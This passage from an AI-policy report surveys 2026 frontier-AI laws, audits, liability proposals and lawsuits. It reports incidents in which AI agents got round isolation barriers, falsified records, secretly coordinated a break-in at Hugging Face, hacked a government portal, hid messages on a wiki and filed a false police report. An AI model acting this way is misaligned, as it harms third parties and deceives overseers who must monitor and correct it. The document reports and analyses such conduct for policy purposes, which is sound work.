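- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
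- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, which leaves only the last kind. The agents got round the barriers meant to keep them apart, and some of them falsified records. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the company, and that cheating on a test does not make 50 deaths more likely. The state could reply that hundreds of agents secretly cooperating to attack another company clearly shows greater risk.

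Both readings are plausible, which is a serious defect in a law meant to give early warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. An earlier version of SB 53 defined incidents more broadly, but legislators narrowed some categories to cases that result in actual harm.

The public would have learned little from a report anyway. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally, normally every three months, but these are confidential too. They must also explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models that get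 round oversight. The law therefore covers systems like the unreleased prototype behind the attack, but the public sees only the company's general approach to them.

### New York and Illinois

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores got New York's RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), several trade groups opposed to the bill compared holding developers responsible for unpredictable harms to blaming a carmaker for every accident on the road. The AI Alliance, an industry group that then counted Hugging Face among its members, called the bill "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Encode campaigned for the bill, and the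 Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organise a letter supporting it from more than 150 parents.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The final version has no ban on risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalties are now a tenth of what the legislature first approved, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) adds that the law has no whistleblower protections.

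New York kept two advantages over California. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) starts that period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. The Act also creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add disclosure requirements without new legislation. Only the large developers pay for the office.

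Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, and added the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. The three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
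| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains how the audit will work. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with experience of frontier AI safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises or take no notes. Within 30 days of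 receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State agencies also get only a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. If a framework promises five tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor would check that the company ran all five and acted on the results, but wouldn't have to judge whether five were enough. Some federal bills would require much more, because they call for evaluations of the models themselves. An audit of compliance would still be useful, since outsiders otherwise have to take a company's word that it keeps its promises.

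OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), while much of the industry opposed it. A representative of TechNet, a network of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Daily Herald reported. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said that no company in the country was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station. TechNet's objection would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe, but their task is to compare a company's conduct with its own written promises, which is more familiar work. Auditors are scarce, but companies seldom train people for a job that no law requires, and legislators gave companies until 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois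 lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments answered concerns from Anthropic and Secure AI Project about auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information.

Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that some of the bill's supporters saw it as only a first step.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a threshold one tenth as high as the states'. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. They must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies with low revenue are not exempt.

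These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which no American state can do under its disclosure law.

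A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to meet their obligations. Its deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does.

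Safety groups wanted the code to require testing by independent evaluators before release. The final text does, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Safety groups also opposed delaying the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models but later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The delay affects everyday harms of the kind AlgorithmWatch investigates more than the dangers FLI or MIRI fear most.

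In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three American laws together resemble the EU's. That is fair for the rules on publishing plans and reporting incidents. But the EU Act also has a gap. Its duties largely concern models that a company puts on the European market, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a prototype used only for research inside an American company, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

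### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two companies gave evaluators more access than any American law required. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

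METR's position is weaker than a bank examiner's in one respect, because an examiner works for the government and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. But METR can publish much of what it finds, whereas examiners' reports on banks are normally secret.

Even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers at least know that something is missing, but they have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it.

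OpenAI announced a similar programme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. A delay of a few weeks might be harmless for a study of how models reason, but it could make a warning about a new model useless if OpenAI released the model in the meantime.

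The agreed scope may matter even more than redactions. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, the scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the public could not learn from their report whether those safeguards were adequate. A law could prevent this by letting the auditor decide what to examine. Illinois's law partly prevents it, because the law specifies what the audit must cover and a company can't cancel the audit after a bad result.

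### Whether disclosure is enough

The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate in September think disclosure alone is too weak. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, says transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They complain that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that lawmakers can't tell whether companies are following even their own commitments. Two sponsors of SB 53, Encode and Secure AI Project, signed the letter.

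SB 53 illustrates their case. A company could publish an assessment showing that its new model might help someone make a biological weapon, say that it considered the risk acceptable, and release the model the same day. This would comply with the law if the company's framework allowed it. California could not use SB 53 to stop the release.

The opposing case is that governments do not yet know enough to write good standards. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to use tests that nearly every model now passes. Disclosure gives regulators evidence for writing better rules, and in the meantime lets journalists, customers and investors put pressure on careless companies.

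Anthropic made a different argument for SB 53 in 2025. It said that most leading developers already published safety frameworks, but competition might tempt them to disclose less. A legal duty to publish would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by becoming more secretive. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but it also applies to safety precautions themselves. Competition could make companies less careful too, especially since precautions usually cost more than publishing a document.

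Bailey is right that disclosure is a sensible place to start, and the organisations largely agreed when they backed SB 53. The dispute is about how long governments should wait before going further. The summer's incidents make waiting harder to defend, because they showed that serious failures can happen inside a company before it publishes anything about the model. The incidents do not show which standards would have worked, although basic limits on what test systems can access would be a reasonable start.

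### The fight over pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Late in the year, Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill but abandoned the idea.

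Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as a problem, according to CIO Dive. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

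A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states too heavily. In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described the prospects for the three frontier laws as unclear.

Only Congress could permanently settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws, and its bills became more favourable to state laws during 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would both have overridden some state laws, but the three main proposals in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

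Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national industry. A company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who never voted for it. They also worry about the cost of following many different laws. Global Relay reported that the political fund Leading the Future called an early version of the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 state bills related to AI that have become law.

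But that total includes research budgets and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A frontier developer faces only three state laws of the kind described here, and they match closely. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours will also easily meet California's deadline. Small companies are mostly exempt. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as "reverse federalism". Under it, states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow the same pattern.

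The differences between state laws could still get worse. New York's new office might demand information that California does not, and other states might write very different audit rules. This is a reason for Congress to set a common standard, but it does not justify removing state laws before there is one, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

Most safety organisations would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. The September letter warns Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". State legislatures can also correct a federal mistake more quickly than Congress can, which is a strong argument to an organisation that expects AI to change greatly within a few years. The argument would be weaker if Congress offered real power to block dangerous models in exchange for overriding state laws. Existing state laws provide no comparable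 power, so an organisation mainly worried about extinction might reasonably take that deal, although the signers of the letter ruled it out.

SB 53 shows that its supporters do not object to uniform rules in general. It overrides new city and county laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It also lets California accept a company's compliance with federal incident-reporting rules if those rules are at least as strict as the state's.

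### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes most state regulation of AI and wants a single national framework. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The Tech Oversight Project says Leading the Future copies Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent heavily on attack advertisements, and has a former Fairshake strategist among its leaders.

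Its main opponent is Public First, led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic was therefore funding the opposite side from OpenAI's president, although both companies supported the Illinois law that summer.

The early results were mixed. In March a group linked to Public First spent about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her Democratic primary. In Illinois that month, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. It also advertised against Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

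Both funds supported candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November does not show which fund did better. Individual races also reveal little about voters' views of AI laws, because candidates also win or lose over their records, the economy and other issues. The money may have more effect on legislators who have seen what happened to Bores and must decide whether sponsoring an AI bill is worth facing several million dollars of hostile advertising.

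## Legal liability for developers

A disclosure law like SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but anyone the model hurts may be able to sue. Tort law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully harmed them, already applies to AI developers. The prospect of paying damages is also meant to give companies a reason to prevent accidents. A company usually understands its models better than any official, and liability lets it choose the cheapest precautions that work.

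### Negligence, strict liability and criminal liability

In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If a developer took every precaution that competent engineers take and its agent still wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would get no compensation. The CAIS Action Fund and Encode backed a version of this standard in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that in its final form required developers to take reasonable care.

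In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the standard for liability but would make negligence cases easier to win. Under his proposal, if a model did something that closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong by a person, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

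Under strict liability, people are liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The law already applies this standard to uncommon activities that are dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He thinks frontier AI belongs in the same category.

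The Future of Life Institute (FLI) agrees, and in July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Under the bill, a frontier developer would have to pay if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of damage to property in a year. The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to make its customers cover the cost.

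A milder model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would have to show that the model was defective, and courts would consider how well people could control it and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. European law is closer to this bill. New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but victims will still have to prove a defect. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one after the year's incidents.

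Criminal liability would apply to executives personally. Aguirre included it among FLI's four demands in September, but he did not say whether prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew of the danger. Serious crimes usually require such proof, but American food and drug law has an exception. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had told subordinates to deal with them. His fine was $250, and courts would probably be much less willing to send someone to prison on that basis. The Sanders-Casar bill would not require prosecutors to prove harm, because its prison terms are for building a banned system.

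### What damages can deter

Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of an accident next year from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do $1 billion of harm and the company would have to pay for all of it, its expected damages fall from $20 million to $10 million. Installing the safeguard saves the company money if it costs less than $10 million, which is also the reduction in expected harm to everyone else. The table repeats the calculation for larger accidents, assuming the company has $100 billion in assets and insurance.

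| Harm | Most that victims could collect | Fall in the company's expected damages | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nothing | Beyond price |

If an accident could cause $10 trillion in damage, the company would refuse a $5 billion safeguard, even though the safeguard would be worth $100 billion to the public. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose nothing more if the damage is greater. In the last row, nobody would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear the case. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but liability doesn't add to that reason.

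FLI's strict liability bill would therefore work best for harms between about $1 billion and the most the developer can pay. That range is wide for a company like Google, but it doesn't include the danger that worries FLI most.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Weil has proposed two remedies. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes one of them, compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising as a company's models gain dangerous abilities. This would guarantee some money for victims if the company went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. A company could not legally release a model that no insurer would cover, so insurers would in effect license models.

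Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Insurers also have limited money. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that sum. A catastrophe involving AI could cost far more. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

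For harm that nobody can insure, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A company that caused a small accident would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked. Suppose the company in the table runs its agents in a way that creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss, such as a break-in at another firm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe:

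- Harm that the company could not pay for: $10 trillion − $100 billion = $9.9 trillion
- Expected cost of that harm each year: $9.9 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $990 million
- Punitive damages for each near miss: $990 million × 10 = $9.9 billion

The company would have to pay $9.9 billion about once every ten years, so it would have reason to spend up to $990 million a year to remove the danger. The payment would come while the company still exists and the victims are alive to sue.

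The sum depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, the award would fall to $99 million. American courts might also refuse to allow such damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the break-in did $10 million of damage, $9.9 billion would be 990 times the compensation. Courts tend to be more lenient about sums set by a legislature, so the proposal would probably need a statute.

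In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. For instance, a developer could block its agents from the websites they had attacked before without changing the agents' aims. He would therefore base damages on how much the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. He concedes that liability probably won't deter enough if the worst disasters are unlikely to give any warning. This is a serious limit for anyone who agrees with MIRI that the first real failure of a superintelligence may be the last. The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some kinds of loss of control produce near misses.

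Ramakrishnan points out that the prospect of a lawsuit discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their own findings can become evidence against them. Better formulas won't remove this problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins and published what it found. It might have searched less thoroughly if each discovery could have cost it billions of dollars. A law could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, much as American aviation rules waive some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes.

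### The SAFE AI Act's rule and other bills

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, meaning anyone other than the developer and its customers. Hashim and colleagues call this an "ambitious liability regime" and mention no need to prove carelessness, so it appears to be strict liability. Customers can refuse a developer's terms or go elsewhere, but Hugging Face, a third party, never agreed to let OpenAI's agents test their capabilities on its servers.

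Several incidents show where the rule might apply. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents also broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal, used a German wiki as a covert message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. The Australian government and the wiki's owners are clearly third parties. The 53 users were OpenAI's customers, so they might have to rely on other laws. A terrorist who persuaded a model to help design a virus would be a harder case, because the developer did not intend that but the model did what its user asked. The rule therefore seems to suit loss of control better than misuse.

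The rule appears to have no minimum amount of harm, which would give it an advantage over FLI's strict liability bill. Without a minimum, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face the cost of the break-in. But ordinary compensation would be small for a company of OpenAI's size and would deter it much less than Weil's punitive damages. Jacobs has also promised civil penalties for companies that violate the Act, though companies normally pay those to the government rather than to victims.

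In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Trahan had drafted a separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, treats AI systems as products. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, a victim who blames a faulty design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is harder to show for an AI model than for a ladder, because often nobody knows which change in training would have prevented a particular action.

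Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect some developers from lawsuits if they disclose enough about their models. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the protection covers professional uses such as medicine and law, and a developer loses it by acting recklessly or failing to publish a newly discovered flaw within 30 days. Unlike ordinary liability, the bill would give developers a reason to disclose, but it would leave some victims with no claim against the developer.

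### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance had wanted something milder than the Sanders-Casar bill, but the court order it requested would be just as drastic while in force.

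The plaintiffs are not asking for damages. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
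- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or safety of the whole community. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

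Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the suit may survive this test. An order halting five companies' research still seems unlikely. California judges can decline to hear such cases when ruling on them would mean settling complicated questions of economic policy, and some will think Congress should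 decide the future of AI. But the suit could help the plaintiffs by forcing the companies to hand over internal documents.

Governments have brought similar cases. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models, and that safety policies should apply to the whole industry rather than one company. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want OpenAI banned from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Bot Mutiny notes another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

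### Industry's objections

Companies often argue that users cause most of the harm. Trade groups opposing New York's RAISE Act compared AI developers with carmakers. That comparison works well for misuse that a developer could not have foreseen, but not as well when agents break into a company that no user asked them to attack. In many cases between these two, a user does wrong but the developer could easily have prevented it. Courts already know how to divide responsibility in such cases, and under FLI's product liability bill each party's share would depend on its contribution to the harm.

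Another objection is that companies can't insure against a catastrophe. This is probably true, but the risk exists whether or not anyone insures it, and if developers aren't liable, the public bears it without compensation. Insurers also avoid new risks simply because they lack data, so supporters of strict liability, who might argue that perhaps nobody should do what no insurer will cover, would be going too far. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957 because private companies would not otherwise build reactors. It could do the same for AI if it thought the benefits were worth the risk to the public.

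FLI's strict liability bill would affect few small developers. It applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it exempts universities, ordinary users and firms that build products on someone else's model. Its rule on open-weight models is more burdensome, because a developer would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release, even though it could no longer control how people used the model. Few companies would publish a very capable model on those terms. However, a general exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because companies with little to lose are the hardest to deter. Compulsory insurance would help deter them.

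The objection that strict liability discourages innovation is harder to answer. One reply, in a commentary published by LawAI, is that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be worth building. Ramakrishnan points out that developers don't receive all of the benefit. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and causes $2 billion of harm, but its developer earns only $1 billion. Under strict liability the developer would not release it, and society would lose a net benefit of $8 billion. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay for the harm, so it could still profit from releasing the model. The example is a good reason to be cautious about strict liability for everyday harms. It matters less for catastrophes, where the harm could exceed any benefit the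 developer doesn't receive.

### Why most organisations also want rules in advance

Weil is unusual in wanting liability to be the main form of AI regulation. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to a Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Ramakrishnan has since called liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because of its effect on research into risks. He wants officials or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate those risks.

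Most of the safety organisations are closer to Ramakrishnan on this point, even when they prefer strict liability to negligence. Liability is a remedy that starts after the harm, so an organisation whose main fear is extinction can't rely on it. FLI's four demands include both liability and licences, and the twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate in September asked for safety standards and audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers how to combine lawsuits with quick relief for victims and legal protection for companies that adopt safeguards.

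Liability can still make other rules work better. A regulator may have too few staff to notice that a company has ignored its own safety framework, but an injured person's lawyers have a strong reason to look. The court can then judge the company's conduct against the published framework. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would create consequences for developers that breach their other obligations, provided that the law offers no blanket protection from lawsuits. It was commenting on a plan in which a frontier developer accepted such liability in principle but left lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

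## What governments and companies have accepted

By early December 2026 the leading American AI companies had promised to hire outside auditors, and about twenty governments had called for compulsory testing of frontier models. None of these companies or governments had accepted a ban on superintelligence. The US government grew more cautious about AI during the year, but it still opposed international controls and relied mainly on voluntary promises at home.

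### The June order

Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) links his later change of course to Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

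The White House also drafted an executive order that asked companies for 90 days of access to their most capable models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. Newsday quotes him as saying that America was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who had objected. PPC Land reports that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

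Trump signed that version on 2 June without a ceremony. Under its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government tests a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The company and the government choose those partners together, and the public would get the model after them.

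Whether the process covers a model depends entirely on the model's hacking ability. A model that could help a terrorist grow a virus, or that tended to resist its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order also says that nothing in this process authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Four days later Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the two documents as a turn towards caution, although both also aim to speed up the government's use of AI.

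The government soon went much further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the export controls, no company could treat a government request as optional. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

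Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September a group of organisations asked the White House to release it, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. The Center for American Progress worries that under secret rules an administration could name one political party as a trusted partner and refuse the other. The Center wants the executive to have a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, which the company could challenge in court.

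### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Trump signed a two-page accord with six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of controls:

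1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

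The first layer would cover an unreleased prototype like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies during training. Several bills in Congress are weaker on this point. The third layer arguably goes further than Illinois's audit law, because it requires the auditor to judge whether the controls work, not only whether the company kept its promises.

But each company designs its own controls, and the other three layers only check those controls. A company that monitored its agents for hacking but not for deception could pass every check and still miss the behaviour that most worries the UN panel. The auditors also report to the company's board. If the board disagrees with the auditors about a risk, the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule the board.

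Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Six days earlier the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the UN Security Council that companies could not manage the danger alone. Signing the accord gave the White House a reason to say that no law was needed yet, although the companies could consistently make a promise while still wanting a law.

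### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

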